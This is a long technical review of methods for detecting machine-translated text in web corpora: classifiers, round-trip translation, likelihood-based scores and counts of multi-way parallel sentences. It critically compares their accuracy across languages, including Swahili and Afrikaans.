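Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023), in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, got steadier results by training a classifier on sentences and then on documents. Using only the English text, it was 81.1% accurate on documents translated from German, compared with 65.6% on sentences. Adding training documents translated from Russian and Chinese raised accuracy to 87.0%.

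A classifier trained only on translations from German was also tested on other source languages. On Google Translate's output, it was 70.8% accurate for Finnish, 70.3% for Lithuanian, 68.6% for Kazakh, 63.5% for Russian, 62.0% for Gujarati and 58.5% for Chinese. On translations from German, it was 65.6% accurate. The signs it learned were therefore not specific to German. This is useful for web text, because corpus builders often don't know its source language.

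### Translation quality and unfamiliar systems

Aharoni and colleagues found, as one might expect, that poorer translations were easier to detect, but later tests have not confirmed this. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no strong link between BLEU and ease of detection. Van der Werff and colleagues trained a classifier on DeepL's output, and it did better on two of the best WMT entries (62.6% and 61.9%) than on two of the worst (57.5% and 50.3%). Chichirau and colleagues' DeepL-trained classifier became more accurate as BLEU rose (correlation 0.70), but their classifier trained on Google Translate showed no significant link.

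Training data can explain the conflict. Aharoni and his co-authors trained a new classifier for each system, so each classifier was trained on examples of the faults it had to detect. A classifier trained only on DeepL output learns to detect the features of fluent machine translation, which clumsy output may lack.

The most extreme result in the Chichirau study came from Finnish. The classifier trained on DeepL's translations from German was 68.7% accurate on DeepL's translations from Finnish, but 30.5% accurate on those from a rule-based system. Both tests contain the same human translations, so the whole drop comes from the machine-translated half, where recall must have fallen by twice the difference, or 76 percentage points. The classifier can therefore have flagged at most 24% of the rule-based sentences as machine-translated. Its 30.5% accuracy also means that it flagged at least 39%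 of the human translations.

A detector trained on current systems could therefore misclassify the web's older machine translations as human. Van der Werff and colleagues think adding low-quality examples to the training data would probably solve this. Accuracy can also drop when a detector trained on one good system is tested on another. Their classifier trained on Google Translate scored 64.9% on Google's output and 56.3% on DeepL's.

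### The 2026 test on English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans

Yemanberhan and colleagues combined these factors and added two low-resource languages, Swahili and Afrikaans. Their English and Spanish training sentences came from European Union legislation. The machine-translated half of the data came from four openly available systems: the general language models Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the dedicated translation model NLLB-200. For Swahili and Afrikaans, they had only 3,000 training examples per language, from FLORES+, a set of human translations made for testing translation systems.

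The English tests used legislation, medical text from the World Health Organization's OpenWHO platform, and conversational sentences from the SMOL collection, translated from Amharic, Swahili and Afrikaans. The Spanish tests used legislation and medical text, and the Swahili and Afrikaans tests used FLORES+ and SMOL. For English and Spanish, three commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also translated the test sentences.

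The researchers also used the same three models as detectors. They asked each model three times whether a sentence was human- or machine-translated and kept the majority answer. The table gives HT recall (the share of human translations each model recognised) for all three models, then MT recall.

| Test | HT recall, Claude | HT recall, Gemini | HT recall, GPT-5 | MT recall, Claude | MT recall, Gemini | MT recall, GPT-5 |
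|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| English, medical | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| English, SMOL | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Spanish, legislation | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Spanish, medical | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
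| Afrikaans, SMOL | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Swahili, SMOL | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The models that Yemanberhan and her colleagues describe as reliable at recognising human text answered "human" most of the time, for human and machine translations alike. On English medical sentences, Claude gave that answer for 90% of the human translations and 84% of the machine translations, so it barely distinguished the two.

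Spanish was the exception, with MT recall of nearly 0.6, but this depended on the prompt. When the researchers added six labelled examples, MT recall on Spanish legislation fell to about 0.36, and HT recall also fell. On English medical text, the examples lowered Claude's MT recall from 0.16 to 0.05 but raised Gemini's from 0.17 to 0.34.

The fine-tuned encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, classified single sentences and chunks of up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences. The table shows their balanced accuracy. The Claude column, calculated from the table above, is for comparison.

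| Test | Claude, sentences | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, chunks | XLM-RoBERTa, sentences | XLM-RoBERTa, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| English, medical | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| English, SMOL | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spanish, legislation | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Spanish, medical | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
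| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Afrikaans, SMOL | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Swahili, SMOL | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

On single sentences, the encoders did not clearly beat prompting a model without task-specific training. Claude did better than both encoders in Spanish and about as well on English medical text. The encoders tended to mistake human translations for machine ones, while the prompted models tended to do the reverse. On English medical sentences, mDeBERTa flagged 69% of the machine translations but also 63% of the human ones.

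Chunks helped in every case except XLM-RoBERTa on English legislation. Much of the gain came from fewer false positives. On the English SMOL test, chunks cut mDeBERTa's false-positive rate from about 60% to 19%, while its MT recall fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The gain may be smaller on the web, because every chunk in the experiment had a single label, whereas Arase and Zhou observed that web pages often mix human and machine-translated sentences within one paragraph.

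The next table shows that MT recall was lower on the three unseen commercial models than on the four systems in the training data.

| Test | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, chunks | XLM-RoBERTa, sentences | XLM-RoBERTa, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.54 |
| English, medical | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.93 |
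| English, SMOL | 0.81 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.66 | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| Spanish, legislation | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| Spanish, medical | 0.81 → 0.70 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.82 |

The loss was between 6 and 12 points in every case, and using chunks reduced it only slightly. Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause, since the commercial models are probably also better translators than the small open ones. All seven translators are recent, so this test doesn't cover old systems. The much larger losses in the 2023 study came from the lowest-ranked entries.

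Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the machine translations into three quality groups by COMET score and counted how many each detector flagged in each group. The prompted models received six examples in this test.

| Detector | Low quality | Medium | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
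| XLM-RoBERTa, sentences | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| mDeBERTa, chunks | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, chunks | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The prompted models mostly caught bad translations, which suggests that they were judging quality rather than whether a machine had produced the translation. On chunks, mDeBERTa's detection rate fell from 0.88 to 0.55 as translation quality rose, while XLM-RoBERTa's hardly changed. The study therefore doesn't show that longer text always makes a detector sensitive to quality. The figures also pool all languages and test sets, so differences among these could explain part of mDeBERTa's decline.

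Yemanberhan and her colleagues take the flat results of the sentence-level encoders as evidence that the encoders respond to stylistic signs unrelated to quality. The false positives suggest that the encoders may instead be poor at telling human from machine translation. Averaged over the nine tests, sentence-level mDeBERTa flagged 44% of the human translations, and a detector that flags a large share of all text would also look insensitive to quality.

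The low-resource results need the most caution. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests include only translators seen in training, so the 0.97 for Afrikaans measures detection of four known systems. Some of those systems may have been trained on FLORES+, which could bring their output closer to the human version. If any of the human translations are post-edited machine output, a detector that correctly flagged the machine wording would be marked wrong. The researchers describe their encoder results as averages over three training runs in one place and as results from a single run in another, so the small variation they report (at most 0.03) may not be reliable.

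The prompted models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models might detect machine translation better, but they also produce better translations, so the figures could rise or fall.

### Native text is a different task

The 2026 study tested its detectors only on translations, so its false-positive rates apply to human translations and not to native text. A detector whose only labels are human translation and machine translation must assign one of them to native text too. Distinguishing machine translation from native text may require different clues than distinguishing it from human translation.

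The features that distinguish machine translation from native text only partly help distinguish it from human translation, as results on the German–English collection of van der Werff and colleagues show. In the half of the collection that was originally English, the human class is native English, and the machine class is human translations into German that DeepL translated back into English. A classifier trained on this half alone was 59.5% accurate at separating human from machine translation, compared with 66.3% for one trained on a similar number of texts that were originally German.

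Machine translations may be easier to distinguish from native text than from human translations. When Aharoni and colleagues replaced the human translations of their test sentences with other sentences from the same parliamentary proceedings, classifier accuracy on Google Translate output rose from 59.5% to 63.3%. A similar change with WMT news raised accuracy from around 60% to around 75%. But the replacement sentences also covered different subjects, and the parliamentary ones may have included translations.

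Van der Werff and colleagues therefore proposed a classifier that separates native text, human translation and machine translation, as did Chichirau and colleagues. Until one exists for a given language, a corpus builder could use one classifier to find translations and a second to identify the machine translations among them, but each would miss some pages. The English classifier of Valentini and colleagues flagged 90% of Google's translations, and chunked mDeBERTa flagged 85% of the unseen commercial models' translations of legislation. If those rates held on the same pages and the errors were independent, the pair would find 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, of the machine-translated pages.

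## Scores based on retranslation and likelihood

The classifiers in those tests were trained on labelled output from particular translation systems, and most were less accurate on output from other systems. Other detectors measure how an existing model handles a text. Round-trip detectors translate the text again and measure how much it changes. Likelihood methods compare the probabilities that one or more models assign to it. Both produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold for classifying a text as machine-translated.

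### Translating a text out and back

A translation system's output tends to change little when the same system translates it into another language and back. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an English sentence from the European Parliament, translated into French and back several times with Google Translate. The first round trip changed the wording in seven places and the structure in three. The second only changed "pleased" to "happy", and the third changed nothing, so the sentence had reached a fixed point. Machine-translated text has already passed through a system once, so it should change less on a round trip than human-written text.

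The 2019 detector works in three steps:

1. Google Translate turns the text into another language and back.
2. Seven BLEU scores measure how many word sequences of various lengths the text shares with its round-trip version.
3. A classifier, trained on human and machine examples, uses the seven scores to label the text.

In one example, the BLEU score for single words was 0.73 for a human-written sentence and 0.96 for the machine-translated version. The researchers tested the method on 2,000 English sentences from the European Parliament and on Google's English translations of the French versions. The best classifier was 75.0% accurate, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method, but its round trip went through French, the language from which Google had translated. With a round trip through Spanish, accuracy was at most 65.6%. Corpus builders seldom know a page's source language, so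 the Spanish result is the better guide to accuracy on web text.

A later version tries to identify the translation system and the language before labelling a text. In *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an encoder for each combination of system and intermediate language, using human and machine-translated texts together with their round-trip versions. The detector round-trips a new text through every combination, picks the one whose output is the fewest edits away from the text, and uses the matching encoder to label it.

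In one example from the paper, a sentence that Google had translated from Russian changed by one edit on a round trip through Russian, while the human version changed by five. Through German, the machine version changed by six edits and the human version by four, so using the wrong language reversed the result.

On movie reviews that Google had translated into Russian and back, the detector was 90.2% accurate. An encoder without the round trip reached 85.2%, and 14 human raters averaged 53.3% on a sample of 100 reviews. The paper's main claim is that the detector also works on an unfamiliar translator, with a score of about 87% against 77.9% or less for the plain encoder. But there the detector's training data included the configuration used in the test, Google and Russian, and the encoder's did not. The next table compares the two on equal terms. All the figures are for reviews translated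 by Google through Russian, and Fairseq is a Facebook system.

| Configurations in the training data | Round-trip detector | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google with Russian | 90.2% | 85.2% |
| Google with German | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| Fairseq with Russian | 70.2% | 75.5% |
| Fairseq with German | 66.6% | not reported |
| All four | 81.5% | not reported |

Without the right configuration, the round trip made detection worse. Adding configurations makes the right one more likely to be present, but it also gives the detector more chances to pick the wrong one. Accuracy with all four was 9 points lower than with the right one alone. The web contains output from far more than four systems, including many that no longer run. A detector would have to retranslate text from Google's old statistical system with its neural successor, which is in effect a different translator.

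Nguyen-Son and colleagues also tested Japanese, which they call a low-resource language. In the 2019 study, the detector was 80.6% accurate with Japanese as the intermediate language and at most 65.2% with Chinese. *Detecting Machine-Translated Paragraphs by Matching Similar Words* (2019), by the same group, also uses Japanese as its low-resource case. Its method measures how well the words in a paragraph fit together and reaches 97.9%. Neither result shows how well a detector would work on text written in a low-resource language, because both studies classified English text and Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili.

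Yemanberhan and colleagues object that round-trip methods need access to outside translation systems whenever they classify a text. This matters little for languages without any MT system, since their web pages can hardly be machine-translated. It is a bigger problem for languages with a poor system, which may alter native and machine-translated text so much that the two can no longer be told apart. The methods also require a lot of computation. Round-trip translating FineWeb2's 5 billion documents with four configurations would take 40 billion document translations.

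### Finding the original in a pair

A translation model can also score a text without translating it, because it assigns a probability to any pair of sentences. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction*, used this to work out which of two parallel sentences, *x* and *y*, is the original. They compare

P(*y*|*x*)^(1/|*y*|) with P(*x*|*y*)^(1/|*x*|)

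Here P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of *y* as a translation of *x*, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in *y*. The exponent converts the sentence probability to a per-token average, so that length does not decide the outcome. The method labels *y* as the translation if the first value is larger. The reasoning is that translations, especially machine translations, use more common wording, which makes them easier to predict from the original than the reverse.

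A machine translated the English sentence "Needless to say, it was chaos" word for word into German as "Unnötig zu sagen, es war Chaos". The model gave the German 0.755 and the English 0.591, so the method correctly labelled the German as the translation. A person translated the sentence more freely as "Es war natürlich ein Chaos". The model gave this German version 0.119 and the English 0.372, so the method mistook the German for the original.

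Across seven language pairs, the method was 75.0% accurate on single sentences translated by neural systems and 66.5% on those translated by humans. On documents of at least ten sentences, in four of the pairs, it was 95.5% accurate for neural translations and 80.5% for human ones. It was only 41.5% accurate on translations from older statistical and rule-based systems, which is worse than guessing, because the model gave their often ungrammatical sentences low probabilities. The method would therefore tend to mistake the web's oldest machine translations for the originals.

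The method also has to choose one side even when both are translations. Wastl and colleagues gave it German and French sentences that people had translated from English, and it labelled the French as the translation 84.8% of the time. Such pairs are probably common on websites that publish one English page in many languages. They could not measure accuracy for low-resource languages, because the available test sets contain mostly translations from English and few into English. Even a correct answer shows only which side was translated, not whether a machine translated it.

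### The translationese index

The simplest likelihood score is the perplexity of the text. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity and lexical density to judge how natural translations are. But perplexity also depends on subject and genre. A paragraph of Dickens, however well translated, is harder to predict than a news report.

Liu and colleagues designed their translationese index to remove such influences. They assume that the log-probability of a translation *y* of a source text *x* is the sum of three parts, which reflect its genre, its author (here, the translator) and its translationese. They then fine-tune two copies of a small language model, one on literal translations and the other on idiomatic translations of the same texts. The index is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

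T-index(*y*|*x*) = log P_high(*y*|*x*) − log P_low(*y*|*x*)

P_high comes from the copy trained on literal translations, which are high in translationese, and P_low from the copy trained on idiomatic ones. Both copies learned from text in the same genre by the same translator, so the effects of genre and translator should be about equal in both and cancel out.

The following table uses invented numbers. Each cell adds the parts for genre, translator and translationese, in that order.

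| | Idiomatic translation of a news report | Literal translation of Dickens |
|---|---|---|
| log P_high | −20 − 10 − 8 = −38 | −40 − 10 − 5 = −55 |
| log P_low | −20 − 10 − 5 = −35 | −40 − 10 − 9 = −59 |
| T-index | −3 | +4 |

The literal model gives the news report a higher log-probability (−38) than the Dickens text (−55), so its score alone would make the idiomatic text look more literal. The index orders them correctly. But if a translator that neither model has seen lowers the Dickens text's log-probability by 4 under the literal model and leaves it unchanged under the idiomatic one, both models give it −59 and the index is 0.

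Liu and colleagues trained models on 28 datasets and tested each on all 28. A change of genre affected the literal and idiomatic models about equally (p = 0.808), but a change of translator affected them differently (p < 0.001).

In the main experiment, they trained the two half-billion-parameter models on 1,000 passages from *Oliver Twist* that the language model Qwen2.5 had translated into Chinese. The task was to tell literal from idiomatic translations. They tested on new passages from the novel, on blog, news, magazine and web texts translated by another model, Llama 3.3, and on German and French translations. The table shows accuracy for the index and several alternatives.

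| Method | Same novel, same translator | Other genres, other translator | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translationese index | 95.8% | 90.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Language model trained to prefer literal translations (DPO) | 89.2% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 95.0% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Log-probability under the literal model alone | 80.1% | 76.9% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
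| Fast-DetectGPT | 74.3% | 68.5% | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Entropy | 73.8% | 71.0% | 60.3% | 61.1% |

XLM-RoBERTa almost matched the index on the novel and fell close to chance on German. However, the comparison favours the scores, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each score its highest accuracy on each test set, while XLM-RoBERTa used the decision rule it had learned in training. A corpus builder has no labels for choosing the best threshold, so the scores would be less accurate in use. AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random literal translation above a random idiomatic one, needs no threshold. The index's AUROC was 0.992 on the novel, 0.855 on German and 0.900 on French, so the index orders texts fairly well in languages missing from its fine-tuning data.

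This transfer may not come from the subtraction. The model trained to prefer literal translations did about as well on German and slightly better on French, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the underlying model's multilingual training may explain the result.

Fast-DetectGPT and entropy come from general research on detecting machine-written text and unfamiliar input. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable than the alternatives a model would put in their place, and entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. Both did worse than plain log-probability on the novel and the other genres. Every text in the benchmark was machine-translated, so the experiment does not test Fast-DetectGPT's intended use, which is separating machine text from human text.

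Results also depended on the scoring model. The model trained on idiomatic translations still assigned higher probabilities to the literal ones, and the AUROC of log-probability fell to 0.315 on the novel. Low perplexity alone therefore cannot distinguish a natural translation from a literal, predictable one.

Liu and colleagues also had more than 30 translation students rate how much translationese there was in 150 ordinary translations by seven systems. The ratings had a correlation of 0.418 with the index, so the index accounts for about 17% of their variation. Five other annotators compared translations in pairs. When all five agreed on which had more translationese, the index agreed with them 84.6% of the time. When they split three to two, it agreed with the majority 57.8% of the time. The index correlated only weakly with quality measures, including COMET, so filtering a corpus by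 estimated translation quality would not remove the same texts.

The index has two basic limitations for finding machine-translated contamination. The models score a translation given its source text, but crawled pages seldom include the source. The index also measures how literal a translation is, not whether a person or a machine made it, so a person who translates word for word could score higher than a recent language model that translates freely.

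### Scores that need no source text

An older likelihood method needs only the text. Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Diet*, trained one language model on 271 million sentences from German news sites, most of them presumably native, and another on news machine-translated into German. They scored each new sentence by comparing its average log-probability under the two models. With a threshold of 0.95, the method classified about 90% of the sentences in a news test set correctly as native or translated.

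The average score was 0.77 for native German, 1.16 for human translations and 1.21 for machine translations. The score can therefore detect translations, but it hardly distinguishes human from machine translations, even though the second model was trained only on machine translation. Topic may also contribute to the gap between native and translated text, since foreign news covers different subjects from German news, a bias that Freitag and colleagues acknowledge.

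They applied the score to the German side of several collections of parallel text from the web. It labelled 30.4% of the sentences in ParaCrawl, the largest, as native, and 39.6% of those in a smaller collection from Common Crawl. If the method mislabelled 10% of each class, the true native share *n* would satisfy

labelled share = 0.9*n* + 0.1(1 − *n*)

This gives 25.5% for ParaCrawl. But the same correction gives an impossible 102.5% for the news corpus, where the method labelled 92.0% as native. The native model had trained on that corpus, so the error rate from the test set did not apply there. It may not apply to ParaCrawl either, and Freitag and colleagues had no labels to check this.

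Newer scores that don't need the source text mostly reuse the output of a classifier. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) defines a "translatedness score" as the probability that a text is a translation, as estimated by a classifier trained on translations and comparable native texts. Griebel and Underwood similarly use their part-of-speech classifier to measure how closely a translated paragraph resembles original English. Like the classifiers of Valentini and colleagues, both scores respond to translation in general, not machine translation in particular.

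Such a probability also needs adjusting when translated text is more common in the crawl than in the classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of native and translated texts gives a page a score of 0.7. If the score is well calibrated and half of the crawl is translated, the page has a 70% chance of being a translation. If 80% of the crawl is translated, the odds are four times as high, and the chance is about 90%.

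### Scores, labels and tags

Most yes-or-no detectors compute a score internally and apply a threshold that their developers chose. Keeping the score lets a corpus builder choose the threshold. Suppose a language has 4,000 native and 6,000 machine-translated documents. A strict threshold might flag 40% of the machine translations and 1% of the native documents. Filtering with it would remove 40 native documents and leave a corpus that is 52% native. A looser threshold might flag 90% of the machine translations and 15% of the native documents. Filtering with it would remove 600 native documents and leave a corpus that is 85% native. A corpus builder with little native text may prefer the strict threshold, while one who needs clean data may prefer the looser one.

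A builder can also keep everything and tag it. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, used a sentence classifier to tag a translation system's training data as natural or translated, then set the system to produce natural output. Human raters judged the results more accurate and fluent. Freitag and colleagues tagged data in the same way using their likelihood score. They prefer tags to deletion because a system can still learn from translated data, which covers subjects that the native data lacks. Keeping this data matters most for languages where deletion would leave very little. However, both experiments trained translation systems, not general language models.

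Tagging makes errors less harmful, but it still requires a threshold for which scores count as native. Freitag and colleagues could set theirs using German news articles whose original language they knew. The usual test set for Swahili is FLORES, which consists of translations from English, so it can show how translated Swahili scores but has no native Swahili for comparison.

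## Evidence outside the sentence: parallel copies, page markup and watermarks

Classifiers and likelihood scores rely on a page's wording. Other evidence of machine translation can come from versions of the page in other languages, traces of translation software in its code, and hidden marks that some translation systems could place in their output. This evidence does not require labelled examples in the page's language, so it is most useful for languages that have few.

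### Counting copies across languages

Thompson and colleagues counted the languages in which versions of the same sentence exist on the web, a number they call multi-way parallelism. A high count suggests machine translation, because a company may pay people to translate its website into five languages, but hardly anyone would pay to have a list of tips for boat owners translated into forty.

They started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in 90 languages that other researchers had extracted from 32 Common Crawl snapshots using LASER. This program converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with the same meaning get similar lists, whatever their language. Each pair has a margin score, which is the similarity of the two sentences relative to their similarity to their nearest neighbours. A high score means the two sentences match each other much better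 than they match anything else.

Each ccMatrix pair covers only two languages. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into larger groups, called tuples, in five steps:

1. Sort all pairs from the highest margin score to the lowest.
2. If neither sentence of a pair is in the new collection yet, start a new tuple with both.
3. If one of them is already there, add the other to its tuple.
4. If both are already there, skip the pair.
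5. At the end, keep only the highest-scoring sentence in each language within a tuple.

The following example uses invented margin scores.

| Pair | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English "Choose your boat carefully." and Spanish "Elige tu barco con cuidado." | 1.25 | The two sentences start a new tuple. |
| English "Choose your boat carefully." and Portuguese "Escolha o seu barco com cuidado." | 1.20 | The Portuguese sentence joins the tuple. |
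| The same Spanish and Portuguese sentences | 1.15 | The algorithm skips the pair. |
| English "Choose your boat carefully!" and the same Spanish sentence | 1.10 | The second English sentence joins, and the last step removes it. |

The result is one tuple of three sentences, each with a parallelism of 3. On the real data, the procedure reduced 21.7 billion sentences, counting repeats, to 6.4 billion unique sentences in 2.2 billion tuples. The next table shows how the sentences change as the number of languages in a tuple grows. The quality score is the average CometQE score, and the last two columns describe English sentences only.

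| Languages in the tuple | Tuples (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of all sentences | Quality score | Length in characters | Conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

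Highly parallel sentences are shorter, and the English ones are easier for GPT-2, an older language model, to predict than other English sentences of similar length. Parallelism is also higher in languages with less data, averaging 8.6 in the ten languages with the least data in ccMatrix and 4.0 in the ten with the most.

Linguists produced the topic figures by sorting 10,000 random English sentences into 20 subjects. Thompson and colleagues then searched online for 100 highly parallel sentences from the conversation and opinion group. Most came from articles that needed little expertise to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. The researchers suspect that website owners publish such articles in English for advertising revenue and machine-translate them into many languages.

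### Does high parallelism mean machine translation?

Thompson and colleagues had no labels showing who had translated each sentence, so they inferred machine translation from the falling quality scores. They measured these scores on a million random pairs in each of eight translation directions. The scores fell in every direction, by between 3.3 points (Japanese to English) and 8.8 points (Chinese to English). They still fell among sentences of equal length.

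The merging procedure could have caused some of this fall, but it is probably not the main cause. The algorithm can build a tuple of eight sentences, which contains 28 possible pairs, from only seven matches. It treats the other 21 pairs as translations because they are linked through other sentences, and small differences in meaning can add up along the chain. If most chains run through English, pairs without English should lose the most quality, but French–German pairs lost about 6 points, slightly less than English–German pairs.

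Thompson and colleagues compared sentences of equal length but not sentences on the same subject, so some highly parallel sentences may score lower because of what they are about. CometQE was trained on human ratings of entries in the WMT translation competition, which has mostly used news, and such metrics are less reliable on other kinds of text. The share of English sentences about news and information falls from 12.2% in tuples of two to 9.5% in tuples of eight or more, while the share of opinion content nearly doubles.

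Even a real fall in quality does not prove that a machine did the translating. The cost of human translation is a better argument. Transposh, a WordPress plug-in, automatically translates a site into 117 languages, so a single blog post can produce a larger tuple of translations than almost any budget for human translators would allow.

However, human translators produced some highly parallel text. European Union laws exist in 24 languages, and the Bible in far more. Religious content makes up 3.4% of the English sentences in tuples of two and 5.4% in tuples of eight or more, perhaps because of scripture. Very short sentences can also match by chance. People write "Thank you for your help" independently in dozens of languages, and ccMatrix would pair these sentences.

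### What the 57% measures

The study's most quoted result is that 57.1% of the sentences are in tuples of three or more languages. The collection contains only sentences for which ccMatrix had found a translation, so this does not mean that 57% of the web is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of the unique English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones in the underlying crawls had a translation. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024) correctly gives the figure as a share of the translations mined from the web.

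Not all the sentences in these tuples are translations. If every tuple of three or more languages contains its original, 820 million of the 3.64 billion sentences are originals, which leaves 2.82 billion translations, or 44% of the collection. Counting sentences also gives large tuples more weight, since a text in eight languages counts eight times. Only 37.5% of the tuples have three or more languages.

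Thompson and colleagues make a stronger claim about small languages, that a large fraction of all web content in them is machine-translated. They base this on the findings that many of the sentences in these languages have at least one translation and that most of the translated sentences are highly parallel. But the first finding covers only the 54 largest of the 90 languages, because total sentence counts for ccMatrix were published only for those, so the conclusion is an extrapolation for the 36 smallest.

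The mining method could also bias the estimate in either direction. Thompson and colleagues compared five online translation systems with human translators on WMT test sets, and LASER similarity to the source was higher for the machine output in all seven language directions, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. ccMatrix may therefore have captured machine translations more readily than human ones, which would inflate their share of the translated sentences. But LASER also misses more translations in low-resource languages, which would make the share of translated text look too small.

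Incorrect matches are another problem. ccMatrix pairs sentences from across the whole web by their LASER scores alone, without checking whether their pages correspond. *Neural Methods for Aligning Large-Scale Parallel Corpora from the Web* (Koehn, 2024) instead matches pages within the same website and then aligns their sentences in order. The resulting collections were two to eight times smaller than ccMatrix, but translation systems trained on them were usually better. For Nepali to English, for example, the system trained on Koehn's data had a BLEU score of 26.0, compared with 7.8 for ccMatrix. ccMatrix was better only for Hindi and Vietnamese.

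Koehn's result suggests that much of ccMatrix is poor in some smaller languages, though the two collections also came from different crawls. The cause could be bad machine translation or paired sentences that don't correspond. Thompson and colleagues would count a native Nepali sentence as translated if ccMatrix had wrongly paired it with an English one, so their estimate may be too high for smaller languages, where their claim matters most.

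A translated page looks unique if the crawler never found its other versions. In *ParaCrawl*, Bañón, Chen and colleagues describe a project that collects translated text by crawling selected multilingual websites. In an early check, they found that Common Crawl contained only 5% of a set of useful pages, although they note that its coverage may have improved since.

A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters. Suppose a site publishes a page in 20 languages and the crawl already contains the Swahili version. If it contains each of the other 19 versions with a probability of 5%, independently, the chance that it contains at most one of them is

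0.95¹⁹ + 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.75

In that case, the Swahili page would have a three-in-four chance of failing to reach a parallelism of 3. If the probability were 30%, it would fail only about 1% of the time. The true rate is probably higher than 5% for versions that link to each other, and combining 32 snapshots also helps.

### After February 2020

The crawls behind ccMatrix run from December 2017 to February 2020. They include years of output from statistical and early neural systems, but hardly any translations by general language models. No study appears to have repeated the count on newer crawls.

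The closest study is of AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages, and higher on little-linked sites (27.5%), such as those of small businesses, than on the most central ones (11.6%).

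These figures do not update the 2020 ones, because the detectors look for the style of language models and do not distinguish translation from original writing. A page translated by an older Google system counts as human-written, while one translated by Gemini may count as AI-generated. Detection was also weaker outside English. One of the two detectors found only 15.1% of the AI-generated text in a non-English benchmark, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English pages.

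Their method of correcting for detector errors would be useful for machine translation, but it needs data from a period when what they detect was rare. They used crawls from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flag human text by mistake. No equivalent crawls exist for machine translation, which was on the web before Common Crawl existed.

### Parallelism as a detector

Thompson and colleagues suggest using multi-way parallelism to filter corpora. They did not test this on labelled pages, so its MT recall and false-positive rate are unknown.

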